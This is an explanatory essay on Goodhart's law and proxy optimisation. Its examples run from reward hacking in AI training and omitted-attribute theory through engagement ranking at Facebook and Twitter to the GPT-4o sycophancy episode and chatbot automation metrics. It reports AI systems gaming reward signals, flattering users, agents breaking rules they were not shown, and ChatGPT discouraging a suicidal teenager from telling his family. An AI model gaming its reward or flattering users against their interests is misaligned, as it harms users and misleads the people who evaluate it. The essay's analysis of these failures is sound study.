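Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One participant in the platform workshop gave an example. Users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60 as well, so a team might use day-7 activity as a proxy for day-60 activity. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity will rise, but users will be no more likely to stay.

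*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in AI training. Early on, high-scoring outputs tend to be good. Further training leads the model to unusual outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this by training against an imperfect reward model, a program that predicts people's ratings, and checking the results with a stronger one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their finding that enough optimisation can lower the score the stronger model gives.

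Later experiments have found the same pattern, sometimes very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward of a model trained on legal questions rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% because it was learning to avoid committing to an answer.

When an AI system optimizes a faulty proxy, the true reward may or may not rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical model in which the true reward starts at 0.31. With one faulty proxy, it rises to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. With another, it falls from the start, because the proxy's largest error is an inflated score for an output that was already common. An early check of the true reward would expose the second proxy but make the first look sound.

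### What happens to the tasks nobody measures

A proxy can be accurate about everything it covers and still leave something out. Suppose an insurer has 12 units of effort to divide among saving money, answering quickly and handling complaints carefully. Each task produces value equal to the square root of the effort put into it, so each added unit of effort adds less value than the one before. The true value is the sum of all three, but the insurer's support-ticket metrics record only savings and speed.

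| Effort on savings, speed, complaints | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

An insurer that starts at 2, 2, 8 puts too much into complaints, so it gains from pursuing its metrics until it reaches the even split. If it continues until nothing is left for complaints, the measured score rises from 4 to 4.9 while the true value falls from 6 to 4.9. Most of that loss comes from moving the last unit away from complaints, which adds 0.21 to the measured score and takes 0.79 off the true value.

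The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A stronger reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better to weaken or drop that reward. For example, a school might pay teachers a fixed salary because a bonus for test scores would encourage them to teach to the test. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this result to AI. The developer of a self-driving car might reward speed less than it could, so that the much less reliable reward for letting other drivers merge still has some effect.

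The advice does not carry over perfectly to a routing program. The weaker incentive works for teachers because those on a fixed salary presumably still want their pupils to learn, but the program has no goal other than its score.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about omitted tasks. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in an AI's objective. More of any attribute is always better, but all of them draw on limited resources. The AI increases its objective as far as it can, and nobody revises the objective along the way. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the AI could give up a little more of it to increase an included one. The zero in the table's last row is an example.

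The paper's main theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. It assumes that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable (formally, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact). Suitable forms of diminishing returns, for instance, satisfy this assumption. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is. The insurer's loss stops at 1.1 because effort cannot go below zero, but where there is no such limit, the loss can keep growing.

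Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the system optimizes a proxy that includes any two of these, the true value, measured across all four, ends up lower than it was at the start.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that everything competes for the same resources. An insurer's chatbot that gives correct answers, for example, both saves money and prevents complaints. Companies also don't optimise without limit, and they change their metrics. The theorem is therefore a poor forecast of what a particular product will do, but a good reason to worry more about omissions as optimisation gets stronger. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. It proves that a sufficiently capable AI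 with a briefly specified proxy causes catastrophe, but that a suitable proxy can leave people better off than today if the AI's capabilities are limited enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have in mind a designer who values the omitted attributes and will regret losing them. But their proof holds regardless of whose utility U represents. If U represents society's welfare, the same loss occurs, but the designer may not mind.

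### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI's objective to a contract. Contracts leave things out because nobody can foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. They argue that gaps in AI objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" for much the same reasons. They borrow the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law, custom, reputation and conscience all supply the missing term.

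Language models learn from human writing, so they might supply some of these terms too. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested this with five models on 48 computer tasks. When the instructions stated all the rules, such as which files were off limits, the models completed 77.0% of runs and kept to the rules in 98.7%. When the instructions left the rules out, the models completed 77.5% but kept to the rules in only 4.7%. The completion rate alone would not have shown this drop.

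The 4.7% figure shows that these agents rarely guessed rules they hadn't been shown. They also seldom asked questions, and Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the ones they did ask would have raised compliance by less than five points. The figure is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately put forbidden tools within the agents' reach and withheld the rules used to judge them.

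*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested more everyday requests. One asks an agent to forward an email thread to a new supplier, and the user would obviously want it to remove internal comments about pricing first. The best of 16 models met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, which partly explains the low score, and newer models may do better. Most of the unstated requirements protected the user. An agent that misses those seems unlikely to be more careful about strangers, but that would need a separate test.

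Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider giving an AI a stake in the whole business, as an owner does for a manager by selling them the firm. A system that labels photographs could earn rewards for the growth of the network, advertising revenue, recruitment and good publicity. Google's software once labelled Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all of these measures. The proposal would help only with harms like this one, which also hurt the company. If the video site's recommender had the site's full profit as its objective, it would just pick x = 5 more reliably.

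### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used this as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. According to the paper, removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

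An algorithm can predict cost accurately and still have this bias, so predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target cut the bias by more than 80% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

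The manufacturer's response suggests that it had been unaware of the problem rather than indifferent to it. The problem was also easier to fix than most, because the patients and their illnesses, unlike the residents of Hall Lane, were already in the data, and outside researchers had done the first round of measurement for free.

### Three ways to put an omitted effect back

The most direct remedy is to add the missing effect to the objective with a weight. Nokhiz and colleagues write this as a cost to minimise,

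f(x) = the firm's own cost + γ × harm to others − δ × benefit to others,

where γ and δ set how much the outside effects count. Somebody has to measure the harm at each setting the system might try, and somebody has to choose γ, which is a price for the harm in the firm's own units. The price need not be exact. If the insurer counted care for complaints at half its true weight, the best split would be 5.33, 5.33, 1.33, with a true value of 5.77. That recovers about 80% of the loss. The bigger danger is that the new measure becomes a target in turn. If the insurer measures care by counting apologies, it will get a chatbot that apologises a lot.

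A hard constraint avoids the need for a price. The insurer could require at least 2 units of effort on complaints and let the system optimise the rest, which gives effort levels of 5, 5 and 2 and a true value of 5.89. Someone must still choose the limit and be able to tell when the system crosses it. The choice matters because the system will usually go right up to the limit. The 98.7% compliance in *AM-Bench* shows that constraints can work well once someone has written them down.

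Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the strictest constraint, under which the AI must leave unchanged every attribute its goal omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. They acknowledge that this constraint is hard to build because it means protecting many things that nobody has listed. It would also preserve existing neglect, so an insurer that already spends nothing on complaints would continue to spend nothing.

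The remaining option is to accept an incomplete objective and revise it at intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if, at each review, the person includes the attributes where a little more of the resource would do the most good. The AI must also waste nothing and change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. If it only moves resources from the attribute where they do the least good to the one where they do the most, and leaves everything else alone, repeated reviews lead to the best possible state. For the insurer at 6, 6, 0, this would mean moving effort from savings and speed to complaints until all three had 4.

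The reviewer has to see everything that matters in time, including what the metrics leave out. A review of Facebook's experiment after one month would have found that users were more active without the quality signals. Even a company that wants to fix a problem may lack the data it needs. Overdorf and colleagues cite *Pokémon Go*, which offered less to players in rural areas and majority-Black neighbourhoods because its maps were based on incomplete data. The game's maker tried to correct this and found it difficult.

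The proof also assumes that the reviewer wants the true value to rise. A video site that bears none of the harm from autoplay could review its metric every week and never change it.

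## Engagement and user approval as targets

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing the goal of the company's product managers from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact with friends and family. Facebook measured progress toward both goals by engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, replies, time spent or return visits. Chatbot companies also track engagement, and they have a newer target, the approval that users express by pressing a thumbs-up button.

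### How a feed scores a post

Facebook's News Feed has more than a thousand candidate posts per user each day, as Lada, Wang and Yan explained in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021). A small model cuts them to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each post. The system combines these predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by it. A last step adds variety, so that nobody gets a long run of videos.

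In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where p₁ might be the chance that the user likes the post and w₁ the number of points the company gives for a like. Models learn the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. Facebook says that it also surveys users about which posts were worth their time, and takes the answers into account when it combines the predictions.

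In March 2023, Twitter published the weights its ranking algorithm gave to likes, retweets and replies. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had done so before. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen's reading of the weights, in which a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply answered by the tweet's author as 75.

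If a ranking system gives 0.5 points for a like, 1 for a retweet and 27 for a reply, whether angry or friendly, an insulting post about a politician can rank well above a friend's holiday photo that the user is five times as likely to like. If the user has a 10% chance of liking the photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.195. If the chances for the insulting post are 2%, 1% and 2%, it scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.56.

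Narayanan was glad that predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", also had a large weight. Users can therefore train the system to stop showing them insults, but the politician's supporters can change only their own feeds this way.

Companies often change the weights but keep the method. In the code that X (formerly Twitter) released in 2026, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

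### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports the point values from internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The five-point reactions included "angry" (Nieman Lab, 2021).

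Zuckerberg said the change was for users' well-being, citing research that passive viewing was worse for people than contact with others, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal memos and training videos describe a second reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, and an employee in one training video combined them, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

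The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed. Tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day, and users found posts from their close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

The company's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were rewriting their posts to provoke. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties may have found the algorithm a convenient excuse, and a Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.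 But the parties were admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them, and the incentive they described follows directly from the algorithm's point system.

One of the remedies Facebook's data scientists proposed was to weaken "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the system expected to collect comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened the boost for civic and health information. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed going further. Her memo about the meeting with Zuckerberg records his condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

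That condition reverses the usual safety limit. The insurer in the earlier example could guarantee a minimum standard of care for complaints and let its system optimise everything else, whereas Zuckerberg guaranteed a minimum level of engagement and let his staff reduce the harm only as far as that allowed. He knew about the problem when he made this decision, because the company's own researchers had measured it and briefed him.

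In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, the executive in charge of ranking, said the drawbacks of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits for such subjects. The announcement came almost three years after the first complaints, and after heavy criticism of the company over the attack on the US Capitol.

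### What Twitter's ranking added

Facebook's memos don't show how much of the hostility came from the ranking and how much from the accounts people chose to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated the two on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each tweet came from.

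The algorithm's selections were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the chronological feed, each by 0.24 standard deviations. If feeds follow a bell curve on these measures, a typical algorithmic feed would score higher than about 59% of chronological ones. The algorithm's selections also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

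Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found a similar gap on X. Researchers scored the feeds of 715 users against a standard scale of 19 personal values and found that the algorithm favoured posts at odds with what each user cared about.

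One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person. The new feeds contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but almost all of that reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before, so the people under attack gained almost nothing from the more pleasant feed.

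Users gave many tweets the same rating, and the researchers had broken those ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets that did not attack opponents, such attacks fell sharply, and readers did not see more content from their own side. This method takes account of an effect on outsiders without showing users posts they rate lower, because it only decides between posts that the user rates equally.

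The audit covered a single point in time, so it cannot show whether anyone's opinions changed permanently. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The audit may also understate the algorithm's influence, since the chronological list came from accounts that the algorithm had helped people find, and from authors who had learned what it promotes.

### Whether a feed changes its users' politics

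The largest test of lasting effects took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to show a random group of consenting users the newest posts first, as they report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw far fewer uncivil posts but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

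*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes two companion experiments that also found no effect on polarisation. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. The other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. The first result weakens the case that the 2018 weights divided the country, since Facebook's data scientists worried most about reshares.

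The results are still weaker evidence about engagement ranking than they seem. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, some of them during the experiment. The comparison group therefore used a version that limited misinformation more than usual. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. This matters mainly for the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did, and only indirectly for the finding about attitudes.

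A bigger limitation is that the experiment changed only some users' feeds. Suppose the Polish party was right that it attacked its opponents more because most of its audience had an engagement-ranked feed. A person switched to a chronological feed would still receive those attacks, because the party would keep writing for everyone else. The experiment compares people in the same political climate, so it cannot detect a change in that climate. A/B tests miss the noise on Hall Lane for the same reason.

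*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed one kind of content instead of the whole feed, without X's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans installed an extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were left unchanged.

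Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the recent trend in American partisan feeling. Both effects are uncertain (the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06), but they go in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when the extension hid such posts, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

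The experiment shows that hostile posts affect how users feel about their opponents. It does not show that X's ranking put those posts there, or that the effect outlasts the week. Participants in the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they visited, shared or posted. If platforms would lose nothing by hiding hostile posts, they have little commercial excuse for leaving them up. But participants who saw fewer hostile posts marked 4.15% of posts as favourites, against 4.96% in the control group. Chance could explain a gap of that size in a study with 727 people, but a platform would want to know whether it was real and could easily find out with its own tests.

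*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), suggests why the Meta experiments found so little. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Meta's experiments had only switched the algorithm off, but some of these participants started on the chronological feed, so the researchers could also measure the effect of switching the algorithm on.

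Switching on X's algorithmic feed made users more active on the platform and moved some of their opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans care about and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. They also started following conservative activists. Switching the feed off had no measurable effect on users' politics. People who left it kept following the same accounts, so much of the same material continued to reach them.

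The 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it against X's default, so they may differ from other users in relevant ways. Neither switch affected hostility towards the other party, which fits Meta's result better than that of Piccardi and colleagues. The two findings on X can both be true, because removing most hostile posts is a much more targeted change than replacing the whole feed. Gauthier and colleagues also cannot tell how much of the shift came from optimising for engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average, but the researchers note that a platform's effects may also depend on its owner's preferences.

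### The GPT-4o update

A chatbot company can ask its users directly whether they like an answer. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and was withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

During training, the model writes several responses, and reward signals rate them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or users' interests.

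A made-up example shows how a harmless-looking signal can do this. Let the main signal give a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer wins as long as

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w,

which means a w below one third. At 30% the model learns to be frank, and at 40% it learns to flatter. Neither signal has changed or become less accurate. OpenAI made several such changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

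Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and launched it anyway.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong with GPT‑4o. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

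The A/B test accurately recorded what it measured, but people can enjoy each compliment and still object once they see how freely the model gives them out. Users can make that complaint only if they recognise the flattery, and the April version made it unusually easy to recognise. For example, when one user asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, the model said the idea had potential.

### Return visits and users in crisis

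OpenAI's account includes little about commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported much of what it leaves out in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the update and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it did too much to keep conversations going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

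OpenAI rolled back only to its March version, which was one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose that version's improvements over its predecessor in mathematics, science and coding.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that began in March or went on for months. If OpenAI's choice of targets contributed to those crises, it did so through earlier and later versions as well.

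A collection of cases also cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and many people in a group that large fall seriously ill in any month. Some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. The conversations are better evidence of the chatbot's role. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, discussed suicide with ChatGPT in the weeks before his death in April 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. A product should not do that, whatever a court decides about the cause of his death.

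OpenAI's own figures have the same limitation. The company and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because lonely people use it more. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate indicates how many people may need help, but not what caused their symptoms.

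There is stronger evidence that people inside OpenAI knew of the risk. In 2020 staff noticed that people were becoming dependent on Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing guidance. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Others at the company had argued that adults should be free to use such an app as they liked. In 2025 OpenAI was still not searching conversations for signs of distress.

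In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold, and by October OpenAI was letting customers choose a friendlier personality. That month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

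### Whether people prefer a flatterer

Experiments can give better evidence of cause than case histories, though they cover milder effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

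This is the clearest case of approval and harm rising together. The user leaves satisfied, and part of the harm falls on the friend or partner who doesn't get an apology. A thumbs-up button cannot record that harm, and neither can a user survey, however carefully worded. The experiments measured what people intended to do shortly afterwards, so they do not show how many relationships suffered.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found the same preference in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that argued back. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made participants more extreme and more certain in their views. Participants also thought these chatbots were unbiased, so they had little reason to complain about the flattery.

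### Advertising in chatbots

Until recently, each extra conversation with a free user used a chatbot company's computing power and brought in no money directly. Advertising changes that, because the company can show ads in those conversations. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said that the ads would not influence the answers and that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The following month Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that it would not carry ads, partly because they would give it a financial incentive to hold people's attention.

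OpenAI's promise about time spent doesn't cover other kinds of engagement. Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the Times that the company also watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Often it does, but the metric doesn't distinguish satisfied customers from people who came back for hours every day during a delusion. The goal of 5% more daily users came before the ads. A company that sells subscriptions and needs to impress investors already has reason to want people back, and advertising adds to that incentive.

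### What engagement gets right

Companies reply that people return to things they value, and much of the evidence supports them. Twitter's users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and most tweets are not about politics. In Meta's experiment, people who lost the algorithmic feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, according to Iyer. If only one platform gives up engagement ranking, it may therefore lose users to rivals that keep it, without making people much calmer.

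Companies also reverse changes that users dislike. OpenAI accepted some embarrassment and withdrew an update within days, although it had passed the company's own tests. But this correction came from user pressure, and users pressed for the opposite change when they missed the older model's warmth. User complaints can protect people from a product that annoys them, but they do less to protect someone in the middle of a delusion, because that person may be the product's most enthusiastic user.

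Engagement and approval targets protect third parties least. When a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person doesn't see the conversation, and the target of a hostile post may never learn how many feeds the post reached. People who have never used X still live under governments that its users help elect. Facebook heard from users within months that their feeds had got worse. It learned of the effect on Polish politics only because its researchers asked the political parties, and no metric then required anyone to act on the answer.

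## What workflow-automation goals count and what they omit

Workflow automation means carrying out existing business tasks with less human labour. Companies that use AI for this care more about cost and speed than about engagement, because a support desk, unlike a social network that earns more when people stay, costs less when they leave quickly.

To automate a workflow, a company has to specify what the system will do, what the work costs now, what counts as success and when a person takes over. For example, an online shop might want a chatbot to answer support tickets about deliveries, returns and refunds under $100. Each ticket might currently cost $6 in staff time. The success metric is often the share of tickets that the chatbot closes without a person, called containment or deflection. The chatbot might hand a ticket to a person if the customer asks for one, or after two failed attempts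 to answer it.

These choices can go wrong in small ways. The shop may count a ticket as closed when the customer confirms that the problem is solved, or when the customer has not replied for 24 hours. The baseline includes wages but not the time customers spend on hold, so shortening the queue doesn't count as a saving. Every handover counts against the success metric, which gives the project's managers a reason to make the button for reaching a human hard to find. MIT Sloan contrasts this narrow business case, based on time or labour costs saved, with one that also includes AI's effects on service quality and the value of workers' expertise.

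### A chatbot that saves $38,500

Suppose the shop gets 10,000 tickets a month and the chatbot closes 7,000 of them at $0.50 each instead of $6. The shop saves 7,000 × $5.50 = $38,500. Some of those 7,000 customers got what they needed and others gave up. If a share f gave up and each of them lost $30 worth of time, customers lost 7,000 × $30 × f = $210,000f. This exceeds the shop's savings when f is above 38,500 / 210,000, or about 18%.

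| Share who gave up | Saving the shop reports | Customers' loss | Saving minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $38,500 | $10,500 | $28,000 |
| 10% | $38,500 | $21,000 | $17,500 |
| 20% | $38,500 | $42,000 | −$3,500 |
| 30% | $38,500 | $63,000 | −$24,500 |

The reported saving is the same in every row, and it also leaves out the time the chatbot may save the customers it helps. If each of them saves nine minutes, worth $3 at $20 an hour, the break-even share rises to about 26%. A shop that ignores its customers' time can therefore underrate a good chatbot as well as overrate a bad one.

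Some disappointed customers will leave, which costs the shop money. Suppose 30% give up, and a tenth of those take their business elsewhere, each costing the shop $50 in profit. The shop loses $10,500, a sixth of what its customers lost, and is still $28,000 better off with the chatbot.

A more visible button for reaching a human would help. Suppose it sends another 2,000 tickets to staff, including 1,500 from customers who would otherwise have given up, and the staff solve those customers' problems. The shop then saves $11,000 less and its customers lose $45,000 less, but the manager's dashboard shows containment falling from 70% to 50%.

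The shop could find out fairly cheaply how many people gave up. Phoning 400 randomly chosen customers at $6 a call would cost $2,400, or 6% of the saving. If they all answered, the shop would know the share who gave up to within about four percentage points. So in customer support, at least, being hard to measure is not a good reason to leave this harm out of the goal.

### Who bears the mistakes

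Customers can complain about a bad chatbot, but people harmed by mistakes in other kinds of automation may not know that a mistake occurred.

| Use | Usual metrics | Who bears most of the errors | Whether they can complain or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Tickets closed without staff, cost and minutes per ticket | Customers with unusual problems | Both, though leaving is harder while the company owes them a refund |
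| Claims handling | Cost and days per claim | Patients and policyholders | They can appeal, but changing insurer won't pay for past care |
| Hiring | Cost per hire, days to fill a post | Suitable applicants whom the software rejects | Rarely, because they seldom learn the reason |
| Staff monitoring | Calls per hour, time at the desk, rule breaches | Workers whom the software wrongly flags | They can complain to the employer that monitors them, or quit and lose their pay |

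An employer's hiring data don't show which suitable applicants its software rejected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants could do a job, and the software shortlists 50 people, 40 of whom are suitable. The employer hires ten of them and is pleased with all ten. It never finds out about the 60 suitable people who were not shortlisted. If the software's errors are random, the total harm may be small, because ten people would have got the jobs anyway. The harm is much greater if many employers use the same software and it keeps rejecting the same people.

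Monitoring can also reach people who don't work for the company. In August 2021, NBC News reported that Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call-centre companies, was pressing employees in Colombia to accept a contract that allowed AI-powered cameras in their homes. The contract also let the company store data about workers' relatives, including children. Six workers told NBC they were worried about it. The contract is good evidence of what Teleperformance wanted permission to do, but not of how often the cameras were used. Apple, one of the company's clients, said it prohibits its suppliers from monitoring staff by video. In December 2022, Teleperformance signed an agreement with UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, on its employees' right to organise. Workers can take complaints to a union, but their children are not party to either the contract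 or the union agreement.

### Klarna's support assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has published unusually detailed figures about its chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's technology. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year. It also reported that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, satisfaction scores matched those of human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, wrote in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that every company it talked to was asking, "How do we get the Klarna customer support thing?"

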